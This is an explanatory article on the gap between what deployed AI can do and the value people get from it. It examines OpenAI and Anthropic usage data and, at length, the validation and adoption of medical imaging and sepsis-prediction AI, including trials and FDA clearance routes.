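# Why capability overhang in deployed AI goes unexploited and what it implies for risk

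## What capability overhang means and how it is measured

Capability overhang is the gap between what AI systems can do and what people and organisations get from them. A hospital may own software that spots tumours but not use it on most scans. An office worker may pay for a chatbot that can analyse a year's accounts but use it only to tidy up emails. The gap matters to economists because it affects when AI will change output and jobs. People who work on AI risk worry that a lot of unused capability could, in principle, come into use faster than institutions can adjust.

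Some AI researchers had long used the phrase narrowly, for abilities that a model possesses and nobody has yet discovered. The wider sense owes most to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which launched a campaign around it in January 2026 and defined it in three different ways in the space of four days. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), a post of 18 January, sets what AI systems can do against the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a report aimed at governments, sets it against "how typical users are using them". And George Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, wrote of an overhang between the people who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. (Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI's programme for governments.)

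These three measures can easily diverge. A firm can use a tool all day and gain nothing from it, and a country can lead the world in usage but still fall well short of what the tools allow. Value is the best measure because extra use matters only if someone benefits from it. Value is also the hardest to measure, which affects much of the data below.

An older term, "hardware overhang", refers to computing power that builds up before there is software able to exploit it, so that a new algorithm could run at once on a huge installed base of machines. The ability itself is still missing in that case, whereas in a capability overhang it already exists, or seems to.

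### Three parts of the gap

"Seems to" matters, because the distance between a system's promise and its results has more than one source.

Elicitation means getting the best performance a model is capable of, through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. The *elicitation gap* is the part of a model's ability that tests have not yet brought out. The *validation gap* is the difference between a system's score in tests and its performance in real use. The *adoption gap* is the benefit that the system would deliver in real use but does not, because people use it little or not at all.

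Unlike an elicitation gap, which makes a system look weaker than it is, a validation gap makes it look stronger. It is odd to count a validation gap as overhang, because the apparent capability was never usable. Training staff or buying licences will not make it usable, though better engineering might.

Suppose a screening programme scans 1,000,000 people a year, once each. Of these people, 6,000 have cancer, and radiologists find 4,500 of them without help from software. A company tests its software on a collection of stored scans, and the results, scaled up to the whole programme, suggest that it would find 1,000 more cancers. In working hospitals, where the scanners are different and staff are hurried, it would find 500 more if radiologists used it on every scan. They use it on only 20% of scans, so the programme finds 100 more.

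| | Extra cancers found | Total found, of 6,000 | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 0 | 4,500 | 75% |
| What the tests promise | 1,000 | 5,500 | 92% |
| Field performance, use on every scan | 500 | 5,000 | 83% |
| Field performance, use on 20% of scans | 100 | 4,600 | 77% |

So 900 of the promised 1,000 are missing. Of these, 500 were never available (the validation gap) and 400 went unused (the adoption gap).

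It is easy to get this sum wrong. Radiologists skip the software on 80% of scans, so one might blame them for losing 80% of the promise, or 800 cancers. But that values the skipped scans at the test score. At the software's real performance they account for 400. A health minister who paid for universal use on the strength of the larger figure would get half of what the budget assumed. (The sum also takes the 20% to be ordinary scans. If radiologists save the software for their hardest cases, all bets are off.)

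The elicitation gap adds to all this. Suppose engineers let the software compare each scan with the patient's previous one, and the test promise rises from 1,000 extra cancers to 1,200. The potential to find those 200 existed all along, but the original test couldn't have shown it. If hospitals still achieve half the test promise, full use would now find 600 extra cancers instead of 500.

The percentages in the last column are the test's *sensitivity*, the share of people with a condition whom it flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. In the invented programme 994,000 people have no cancer, so each percentage point of lost specificity sends 9,940 healthy people for further examination. Software that finds 500 more cancers but lowers specificity by one point raises about twenty false alarms for every extra cancer found. That may or may not be worth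 it, so the false alarms need to be counted along with the extra cancers.

What counts as "use" also depends on whether the AI is assistive or autonomous. *Assistive* AI advises a clinician who still reads the scan, while *autonomous* AI issues a result that no clinician checks. Nearly all AI products sold for reading scans are assistive. IDx-DR, one of the few autonomous products, checks photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes. The invented programme used assistive software, so its 500 extra cancers depend on what radiologists do with the advice as well as on the software.

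### Two cases

Reading medical scans is the case with the longest record. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won the Turing Award, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". Models did become accurate enough to rival radiologists, at least in tests. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, an essay by the researcher Deena Mousa in Works in Progress, describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that beat a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays and runs on one consumer graphics card. The US Food and Drug Administration has since cleared over 700 radiology models, roughly three-quarters of all medical AI devices. Yet Hinton's advice on training was wrong for at least a decade. In 2025 American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places, vacancies stood at an all-time high, and the average radiologist earned $520,000, over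 48% more than in 2015.

Counting users can understate capability overhang. By that measure, protein structure prediction has hardly any, yet most of its medical benefit is still to come. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google's AI company DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts it from the amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment. DeepMind released the code and a large database of predictions for free, and biologists quickly adopted the tool. But knowing a protein's shape is only an early step in developing a drug. Patients benefit only after chemists have found a molecule that works and doctors have tested it on people.

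### What OpenAI's figures compare

OpenAI measured the overhang by counting reasoning tokens, the small chunks of text that a model generates while it works through a problem before answering. Among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. Part of that difference came from sending more messages; per message, the ratio was almost three. The average OpenAI employee used fifteen times as many as the typical subscriber. Among the more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, leading countries used three times as many per person as lagging ones.

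The sevenfold figure compares users with one another, not with what the model could do, so OpenAI calls it an "imperfect proxy" in a footnote. If every subscriber doubled their use, they would all move closer to the model's limits, but the ratio would still be seven. It would fall if the heaviest users cancelled, which would leave nobody better off. OpenAI argues that the number understates the overhang because it leaves out the most advanced customers, who pay for more expensive plans or connect to the models directly. That would be right if everyone else should be using the model as much as the heaviest users do, but it is hard to see why they should, since the median subscriber may simply have easier questions.

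heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* makes the same complaint about another of the report's statistics. Of the people who actively use ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 19% have never tried its data analysis. Some of them, the German news site points out, may have no data to analyse.

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published in August 2026, makes a newer comparison of the same kind, between firms. It ranks OpenAI's business customers each month by output tokens (text generated) per active user. In June, the top tenth generated 8.3 times as many as firms in the middle of the ranking, up from 2.6 times in January. The middle firms' token use also grew, by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8 over the past year, depending on the industry. By June, 64% of the output came from Codex, OpenAI's agent, which carries out long tasks step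 by step and generates a lot of text in the process. The ratio was bound to widen once the leading firms moved work to agents, whether or not they got more value from it, so its rise is not clear evidence that the overhang tripled. OpenAI grants that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value, since a short answer can be worth a lot and a long one very little.

OpenAI, which produced these figures, sells the product it says people should use more. Its post announcing the August figures, *From assistance to execution* (2026), ends by advising executives to close the gap by spreading agents through their companies. The counts are probably accurate, but OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason for caution about what it chose to count and about its inference from heavy use to benefit. The January report bases that inference on a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 firms, in which people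 who used more advanced features also reported saving more time. Workers whose jobs suit the software would report both, so the correlation is weak evidence of what a reluctant colleague would gain. OpenAI also cannot see how much people in a "lagging" country use its competitors' models, as heise online notes.

In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans goes further and reads talk of a gap as a way to avoid admitting weak product-market fit (how well a product meets customer demand). Only 5% of ChatGPT's users pay, and 80% of all users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day on average. Evans argues that if people cannot think of anything to do with a chatbot on an average day, a better model will not obviously change that.

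This is a good objection, but it contains two explanations with different consequences. If most people have little need for what the models can do, the overhang is much smaller than OpenAI supposes. If instead the chat window is a poor way to use the model (Evans mentions users stuck in front of a blank screen), the capability is real but nobody has yet built the product that delivers it, which is still an adoption gap. Business use since mid-2025 is some evidence against the idea that demand is weak everywhere. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, found that firms which had signed up by June 2025 generated about four times as much output by March 2026, which they would not have done if they had found no use for the product.

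The same study tested whether companies that already earned more per employee went on to use ChatGPT more heavily. Emily Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, reported that it showed no statistically significant link between a company's revenue per employee and how much its employees use AI. This result is less damaging to the idea of capability overhang than it sounds, because the revenue figures date from before the usage, as a correction to Forlini's article makes clear, and so cannot show whether AI raises revenue.

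Such companies were more likely to adopt it. Among adopters, it is unclear whether they also used it more intensively. For output tokens per employee, the estimated coefficient was 0.036 with a standard error of 0.094, which is consistent with a moderate relation in either direction, and Chatterji and colleagues describe the estimates as too imprecise for a strong conclusion. Three of the five authors work for OpenAI and the other two were its paid contractors, so they deserve credit for publishing the table. They did not measure changes in revenue, output or productivity after adoption. That comparison would help assess the overhang in the sense of value, and Forlini is right to ask why it is missing.

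### Feasible tasks and observed tasks

*Labor market impacts of AI*, published in March 2026 by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, comes closer to comparing use with potential. Massenkoff and McCrory started from a US government database that lists the tasks in around 800 occupations. To measure potential, they used 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which score a task 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would take extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. To measure use, they checked which of the feasible tasks appear often enough in work-related traffic to Anthropic's Claude models. They then averaged the results for each occupation, weighting tasks by the time workers spend on them.

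In computing and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were rated feasible, and Claude covered 33%. In office and administrative work, 90% of tasks were rated feasible. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, had no coverage.

The 61-point gap between 94 and 33 is a less precise measure of unused capability than Fortune (2026) implied when it presented the result as a map of the jobs AI performs against those it could perform. The 94 rests on ratings from early 2023, and models have improved enormously since, so it is probably too low. But the ratings are judgements about speed, and no one tested each task in a real workplace to see whether the result was any good, so for some tasks they may be too high. The 33 covers only Claude, so it leaves out, for example, an accountant who does everything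 with ChatGPT.

The weighting matters even more, because a task that Claude fully automates counts as covered, while a task in which Claude helps a person who stays in charge counts as half covered. If everyone in an occupation used Claude for every task, but only as a helper, coverage would stop at 50% and the chart would still show a wide gap. Massenkoff and McCrory were studying which jobs AI might displace, and the weighting makes sense for that purpose. But the gap overstates the unused benefit, since assistance can be worth as much to the worker as automation.

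Even so, some of the distance is surely an adoption gap. The raters marked authorising drug refills as fully feasible, and Massenkoff and McCrory agreed, but they had never seen Claude do it. Massenkoff and McCrory list legal constraints, special software, the need for human checking and the models' own limitations among the likely reasons for such absences. The models' limitations belong to the validation gap, and the data don't separate them from the other reasons.

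Observed use may carry information that feasibility ratings lack. Anthropic found that for every 10 points of extra coverage, official US projections of an occupation's growth to 2034 were 0.6 points lower. It found no such relation with the feasibility ratings alone. The effect is small, and projections are forecasts, not outcomes, but this is a reason to be cautious about predicting a job's future from what AI could do in it.

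### How many radiologists use AI

For scan reading there are no usage logs on this scale, and the evidence comes mostly from surveys, the newest of which show high use. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, 75% of UK radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier, and 58% used it to help find features of interest on scans. Every department's clinical director answered this census, which the College published in June 2026. In the United States, *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% of departments specialising in the brain and nervous system reported using AI, mainly for strokes.

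Both surveys count departments, so a department that runs one tool on suspected strokes counts the same as one that runs software on every scan it takes. Surveys of individual doctors give lower numbers. Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all. HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists* covers a 2025 survey of 708 radiologists in 50 countries, of whom 57% did not use AI routinely. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports that, among 215 members of the US Society of Breast Imaging, about 47% had implemented software for detecting cancer. These three figures measure different things (any use, routine use and implementation), so they can't be read as a trend.

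The term "AI" can also cover many different things. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that over 80% of 1,692 US doctors of all specialties used AI in their work, double the share in 2023. Most of that use was for paperwork and summaries, including summaries of medical research. A radiologist who reports using AI may therefore never have used it on a scan.

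Survey results also depend on who replies. In 2018, Codari, Melazzini and colleagues asked 24,000 European radiologists what they expected from AI, and 675 (2.8%) replied (*Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology*, 2019). People who are enthusiastic or worried about AI are more likely to answer than people who are indifferent. The British census had a complete response, so it avoids this problem and deserves more weight than the other surveys.

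None of these surveys measures the share of scans on which radiologists actually use the software, which is what the invented programme depended on. A rare study of practice shows how far that share can differ from the share of radiologists who have used AI. Lynn Antonopoulos, writing in the daily bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America, described a network of 20 imaging centres where 91% of radiologists had used AI tools. The researchers examined nearly 400,000 scans that the tools had processed between January 2021 and June 2025. If those were all the scans the tools processed, and the centres shared them evenly, each centre put about a dozen scans a day through AI.

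The Royal College of Radiologists concludes that AI is not yet reducing radiologists' workloads overall. AI for drafting reports has the best record, but only 24% of the departments using it say that it reduces their work. Since only 11% of departments use it, fewer than 3% of all departments report this benefit. Wintermark and colleagues likewise found that American departments perceived a minimal effect on workload.

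This pattern would appear if the tools ran on too few scans, or if they ran on plenty but helped very little. The American departments reported problems of both kinds. They said cost and the difficulty of fitting the software into existing systems were among the main barriers to adoption, and they also reported uneven performance, false positives and little evidence that the tools work.

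## Why accuracy on test scans does not carry over to hospitals

The uneven performance and false positives that American radiology departments report reflect a validation gap. A developer tests software on scans from particular machines and patients, but the hospital that buys it has different machines and patients.

Developers often report the test result as an AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen scan with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

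### One hospital's scans

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) was an early test of whether such scores hold up at other hospitals. The researchers rebuilt CheXNet, the 2017 pneumonia detector, and trained versions of it on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The NIH version scored 0.750 on new NIH scans but 0.695 on Mount Sinai scans. The Mount Sinai version scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai scans but 0.717 on NIH scans. Both also scored slightly lower on scans from a third hospital system, in Indiana, but only 39 of those 3,807 scans showed pneumonia, so these drops may be noise.

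These drops are modest, but some tools lose as much as 20 percentage points, according to Works in Progress. A buyer would therefore want to know how many hospitals' scans a product has been tested on, but manufacturers often don't say. Stanford HAI's *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (2022) summarises a review of 130 AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed onto the market between 2015 and 2020. Of these, 72% had no public report of testing at more than one site.

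Of the 93 devices behind the 72%, 89 had no reported number of test sites, so the figure does not mean that 72% were tested at one hospital. HealthITAnalytics' *FDA Evaluations of Medical AI Devices Show Limitations* lists a number of sites for only 41 devices, of which four (about 10%) had one site and eight had two. Works in Progress gives a higher single-hospital share for 2024, 38% of the models with a reported number. Because so many manufacturers did not report one, neither 10% nor 38% is a safe estimate for the whole market.

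Disclosure has improved since. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details from 1,227 FDA summaries. The share that mentioned testing at several sites rose from 20% to over 50%, while the share that mentioned prospective testing, in which the software runs on new patients as they arrive, stayed around 10%.

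### Scanners

Equipment also differs between hospitals, and between departments within a hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards used portable X-ray machines from Konica Minolta and the emergency department used ones from Fujifilm, whose images the hospital stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues trained a model that told the two departments' scans apart without error. Because 41% of the ward patients had pneumonia, against 33% of the emergency patients, a pneumonia detector could raise its score by recognising which machine took the scan. It would lose that advantage when the hospital replaced the machines.

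Testing on several makes of scanner would expose this. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* found that about two thirds of the pathology studies that described their scanners used only one platform. Radiology looks better because most products had been tested on several scanners across all their studies, although only a quarter of individual studies used several.

### Clear-cut cases

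Developers need a correct answer for every scan to score a model, but radiologists disagree about many scans. Developers therefore tend to keep the scans on which two or three experts agree, and to discard images that are dark, blurred or taken at an odd angle. Works in Progress points out that this overrepresents cases that doctors already diagnose well, where help is least useful.

*Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* tested a model on images from the collection that had supplied its training data and on a separate set from the World Health Organization. Models normally do worse on outside images, but this one's AUCs were 5 to 11% higher on the WHO set. The researchers attributed the gain to human readers having agreed on more of the WHO images. Hospitals also have to read doubtful scans, so a model's accuracy on a test set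 with fewer of them may not carry over.

*Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* describes four standard models that did well on a public dataset from one children's hospital in Guangzhou. The researchers then repeated the experiment with images from a hospital in Hainan, where diagnoses also relied on tests for the germ responsible. One model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.19, and its score for viral pneumonia fell by 0.32. The two hospitals surely differed in other ways, so stricter diagnosis may not explain the whole drop.

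### Shortcuts

In the most quoted result from Zech and colleagues, a model trained on scans from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new scans from those two hospitals and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. The drop appears to show that the model does much worse at hospitals it wasn't trained on.

But the same model scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. It did no worse on the Indiana scans than on either of these, so the result that needs explaining is its 0.931 on the two hospitals' scans combined.

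Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the scans from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without examining the lungs, would have scored 0.861 on the combined test. Models can easily identify which hospital a scan comes from, and one that Zech and colleagues trained to do so was right more than 99.9% of the time for these two. One clue was a small metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other regions of the image also revealed the hospital.

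An experiment confirmed that the model was exploiting the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals. Each training set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. With pneumonia in 5% of patients at both, the model scored 0.739 on the hospitals it was trained on and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the first score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. So adding a second hospital to the training data, the obvious fix for relying on one, can make a model less accurate elsewhere if the two hospitals have very different patients.

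Testing a model at another hospital does not reveal every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube shows up clearly on the X-ray. A model that has learned to look for the tube instead of the collapsed lung will do well at any hospital where doctors use these tubes. But it will miss patients who arrive in the emergency department with a collapsed lung and still need a tube.

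### Rare disease

Even if none of this goes wrong and a model keeps the sensitivity and specificity it had in the test, its alarms can be far less reliable in the hospital, because sick people usually make up a much larger share of test sets than of real populations.

Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 100,000 people.

| | Half have the disease | 6 in 1,000 have it |
|---|---|---|
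| People with the disease | 50,000 | 600 |
| Correctly flagged | 45,000 | 540 |
| People without it | 50,000 | 99,400 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5,000 | 9,940 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 90% | 5% |

In general, if p is the share of people who have the disease, the chance that a flag is right is

sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

When p is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so the share of flags that are correct depends almost entirely on specificity. For half the flags to be correct at a prevalence of 6 in 1,000, the model would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

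This happened with real scans in the study by Zech and colleagues, who set their combined model's threshold to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases. At Mount Sinai, 49% of the model's positive results were correct. In Indiana, where 1% of scans showed pneumonia, only 1.3% were correct. Most of the drop came from pneumonia being rarer in Indiana. The model's specificity was also lower there (23% against 45%), but even at 45%, fewer than 2% of its positive results would have been correct.

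Whether a 5% hit rate is acceptable depends on what follows a flag. It may be fine if a radiologist spends thirty seconds taking another look, but not if the patient has a biopsy.

### A sepsis model that hospitals bought first and tested later

The best-documented validation gap in a widely used product comes from outside radiology, in a model that predicts sepsis. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Over half of American hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which released a model in 2018 that scores every inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals switched it on. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

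*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but still missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

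University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the difference to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. As with the chest tube, a model built this way learns to recognise patients whom doctors already suspect are ill. When the Michigan researchers removed the scores that came after a clinician had acted, much of the model's apparent accuracy disappeared. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. That is fair to Epic, but a hospital can judge whether the alerts will help only by using the Michigan definition.

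Michigan's result was not an outlier, though results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the model, and 0.47 is worse than guessing. Anyone who measured capability overhang by counting users would have classed this product as a success.

### What newer models have changed

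In 2022, Epic replaced its sepsis prediction model with one that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new model on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Its AUCs were between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's claims, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model at the same health systems.

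So local tuning appears to close much of the gap, but because every site tuned the model, the results don't show how it performs without tuning. Because sepsis is rare, most alerts were still false alarms, and only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases. Hospitals also can't copy each other's settings, since that threshold was a score of 14 out of 100 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. The results leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

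By August 2025, 95 organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one. The organisations on the old version have a true adoption gap, because the same supplier already offers a better tool.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled breast screening studies published from 2015 to 2025 and found an AUC of about 0.89. But a new programme should expect its own AUC to fall anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96, and the year of publication did not explain the spread. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one product in Norway and found that the newer one improved only on cancers that radiologists had already caught at screening. It gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of those cancers, up from 87.1%. For cancers that surfaced between screenings, the figure was 44.5%, compared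 with 45.0% for the older version.

Most radiology products detect one condition in one kind of scan. Works in Progress suggests that general-purpose models, which handle many conditions and kinds of scan, may widen the range of scans that software can help with. But this breadth does not guarantee that they will keep their accuracy better when moved between hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained their models on nine diagnoses at once, and the models still relied on the shortcuts.

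### What it takes to close the gap

A hospital wants to know whether patients do better when its staff use the software. Tests on stored scans can't show this, because radiologists may rely too heavily on the software's prompts or ignore them. Yet *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) reviewed the FDA's documents on 717 radiology devices and found that only 8% had been tested with a person in the loop.

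The best evidence comes from breast screening, and it shows how much work this takes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, software marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the rest.

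The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those that appear between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Finding more cancers at screening helps women only if it spares them harm later, and the interval cancer rate is a reasonable early sign of whether it does. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

That is 12% lower, but MASAI did not prove a reduction. It was designed to show non-inferiority, which here meant ruling out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial passed narrowly, but the result is also compatible with no benefit. In absolute terms, about 82 women had interval cancers with AI, compared with 93 without it, in a trial of more than 100,000.

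Other results were firmer. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Even if AI had no effect on interval cancers, the reduced workload would be worth having.

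The German study PRAIM was over four times as large and much easier to run. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, collected data on 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, with scanners from five manufacturers. Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women for further tests.

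PRAIM was not randomised, however, and radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the software. Some used it to read the scans it had tagged as normal quickly, then switched to their usual program for the difficult ones, which left more of the cancers in the group without AI. The raw rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without. The researchers adjusted these to 6.7 and 5.7 by giving more weight to scans that could equally well have ended up in either group. The size of the reported effect depends heavily on this adjustment, which more than doubled it.

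A figure that needs no adjustment gives this result some support. The software raised an alert when a radiologist judged a scan normal that the software had rated highly suspicious. After accepting these alerts, radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The second radiologist might have caught some of these anyway, but 0.8 is close enough to 1.0 to make the adjusted result believable.

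The benefit of finding the extra cancers is less clear. More than half were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. In some women these cells would never have become dangerous, and finding them exposes those women to treatment they do not need. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, which would help settle the question. Some of its authors work for Vara, the company that sells the software.

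### The cost of waiting

MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. Much of that time was unavoidable, because the last women joined in December 2022 and the researchers then had to wait two years to see who developed cancer. The software was updated in the meantime. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and the Norwegian researchers were already testing version 2.1.

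Women elsewhere were screened without the system in those years. For a rough estimate of the difference it could have made, suppose the hypothetical programme that screens 1,000,000 people a year had adopted it on the day MASAI began, with the same results. Over four and three-quarter years, screening would have found about 6,600 more cancers. Many of these would have come to light later anyway, and some would never have caused harm, so interval cancers are a better measure. There would have been about 1,000 fewer of them, though the trial's confidence interval gives a range from 2,900 fewer to 1,500 more. No trial of AI in breast screening has reported on deaths, so nobody can yet estimate how many lives the system would have saved, if any.

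Waiting probably did delay diagnosis for some women. But in 2021 the programme would have had to adopt the software without such results, so declining it did not mean passing up a known benefit. Hospitals that adopted Epic's first sepsis model had taken a similar risk and not got the benefit they hoped for, as had the American clinics that bought an earlier generation of mammogram software in the 1990s.

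The case for waiting until 2026 is weaker. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes MASAI's interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference just missed statistical significance, but it was good evidence that detection had not fallen. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably have started using AI then, provided it kept monitoring its results.

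PRAIM shows that a health system can use a tool and study it at the same time. In Germany, 260,739 women had AI-supported screening while the Swedish researchers were waiting for their results. If the German sites had switched the software on and off in randomly chosen weeks, they could have screened just as many women with it and produced much stronger evidence.

Few other products have comparable evidence. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* linked only 34 of the AI devices cleared in the United States by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices and found 12 whose reported clinical study was randomised. For most of the rest, a hospital that waits five years will learn little, because nobody is running the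 trial.

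## How regulators and payers decide what medical AI may do

To sell scan-reading software in the United States, a company usually has to persuade the FDA that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. It does not need a trial like MASAI. FDA clearance makes the software legal to sell for a stated purpose, but does not oblige hospitals to buy it or insurers to pay for it.

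### From submission to sale

The usual route is *510(k) clearance*, named after a section of American device law. The manufacturer picks a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate, and argues that its own product is "substantially equivalent". According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by a life-sciences consultancy, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA usually decides within 90 days of review time. Including the time companies spend answering its questions, the median for AI devices cleared in 2025 was 142 days.

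About 97% of the AI devices authorised up to 2023 took this route. Equivalence is a weak guarantee if nobody ever showed that the predicate helped patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives reliance on predicates as one reason companies run so few rigorous trials. Researchers had tested only the three devices in its title on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

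The maker of a product with no predicate can apply for *De Novo* classification, which covers new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device. The FDA aims to decide within 150 review days, and a product granted the classification can serve as a predicate for later ones. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which typically requires independent clinical evidence. Only 0.4% of AI devices had gone through premarket approval.

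The evidence a company must provide also depends on what its software does. Assistive software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms or chest X-rays used to need premarket approval. In 2018 the FDA proposed moving it to the 510(k) route, and it did so in a final order, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020). AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II* reported at the time that, in return, the agency wanted evidence that people read scans better with the software than without it. Companies get this evidence from reader studies, in which several radiologists read the same stored scans with and without the software. Few radiology devices have been tested this way, probably because many products measure organs, improve images or sort the reading queue, and so fall outside this rule.

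A reader study makes no sense for autonomous software, since there is no reader whose work it could improve. The evidence has to come from the software's own sensitivity and specificity. IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine when the FDA authorised it through De Novo in April 2018. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes it as reading retinal images in primary care for one disease, diabetic retinopathy. Such a narrow claim is much easier to test. A radiologist who checks a chest X-ray for pneumonia may also notice a tumour, so software that replaced the radiologist would have to be good at finding both.

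An update that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness ordinarily needs another 510(k), so hospitals may go on using an old version while the company prepares a submission for a better one. A *predetermined change control plan* avoids some of this delay. In its original submission, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and how it will assess the effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission. For example, it might commit to retraining its model on images from a new make of scanner and to releasing the updated model only if sensitivity does not drop on a new set of scans.

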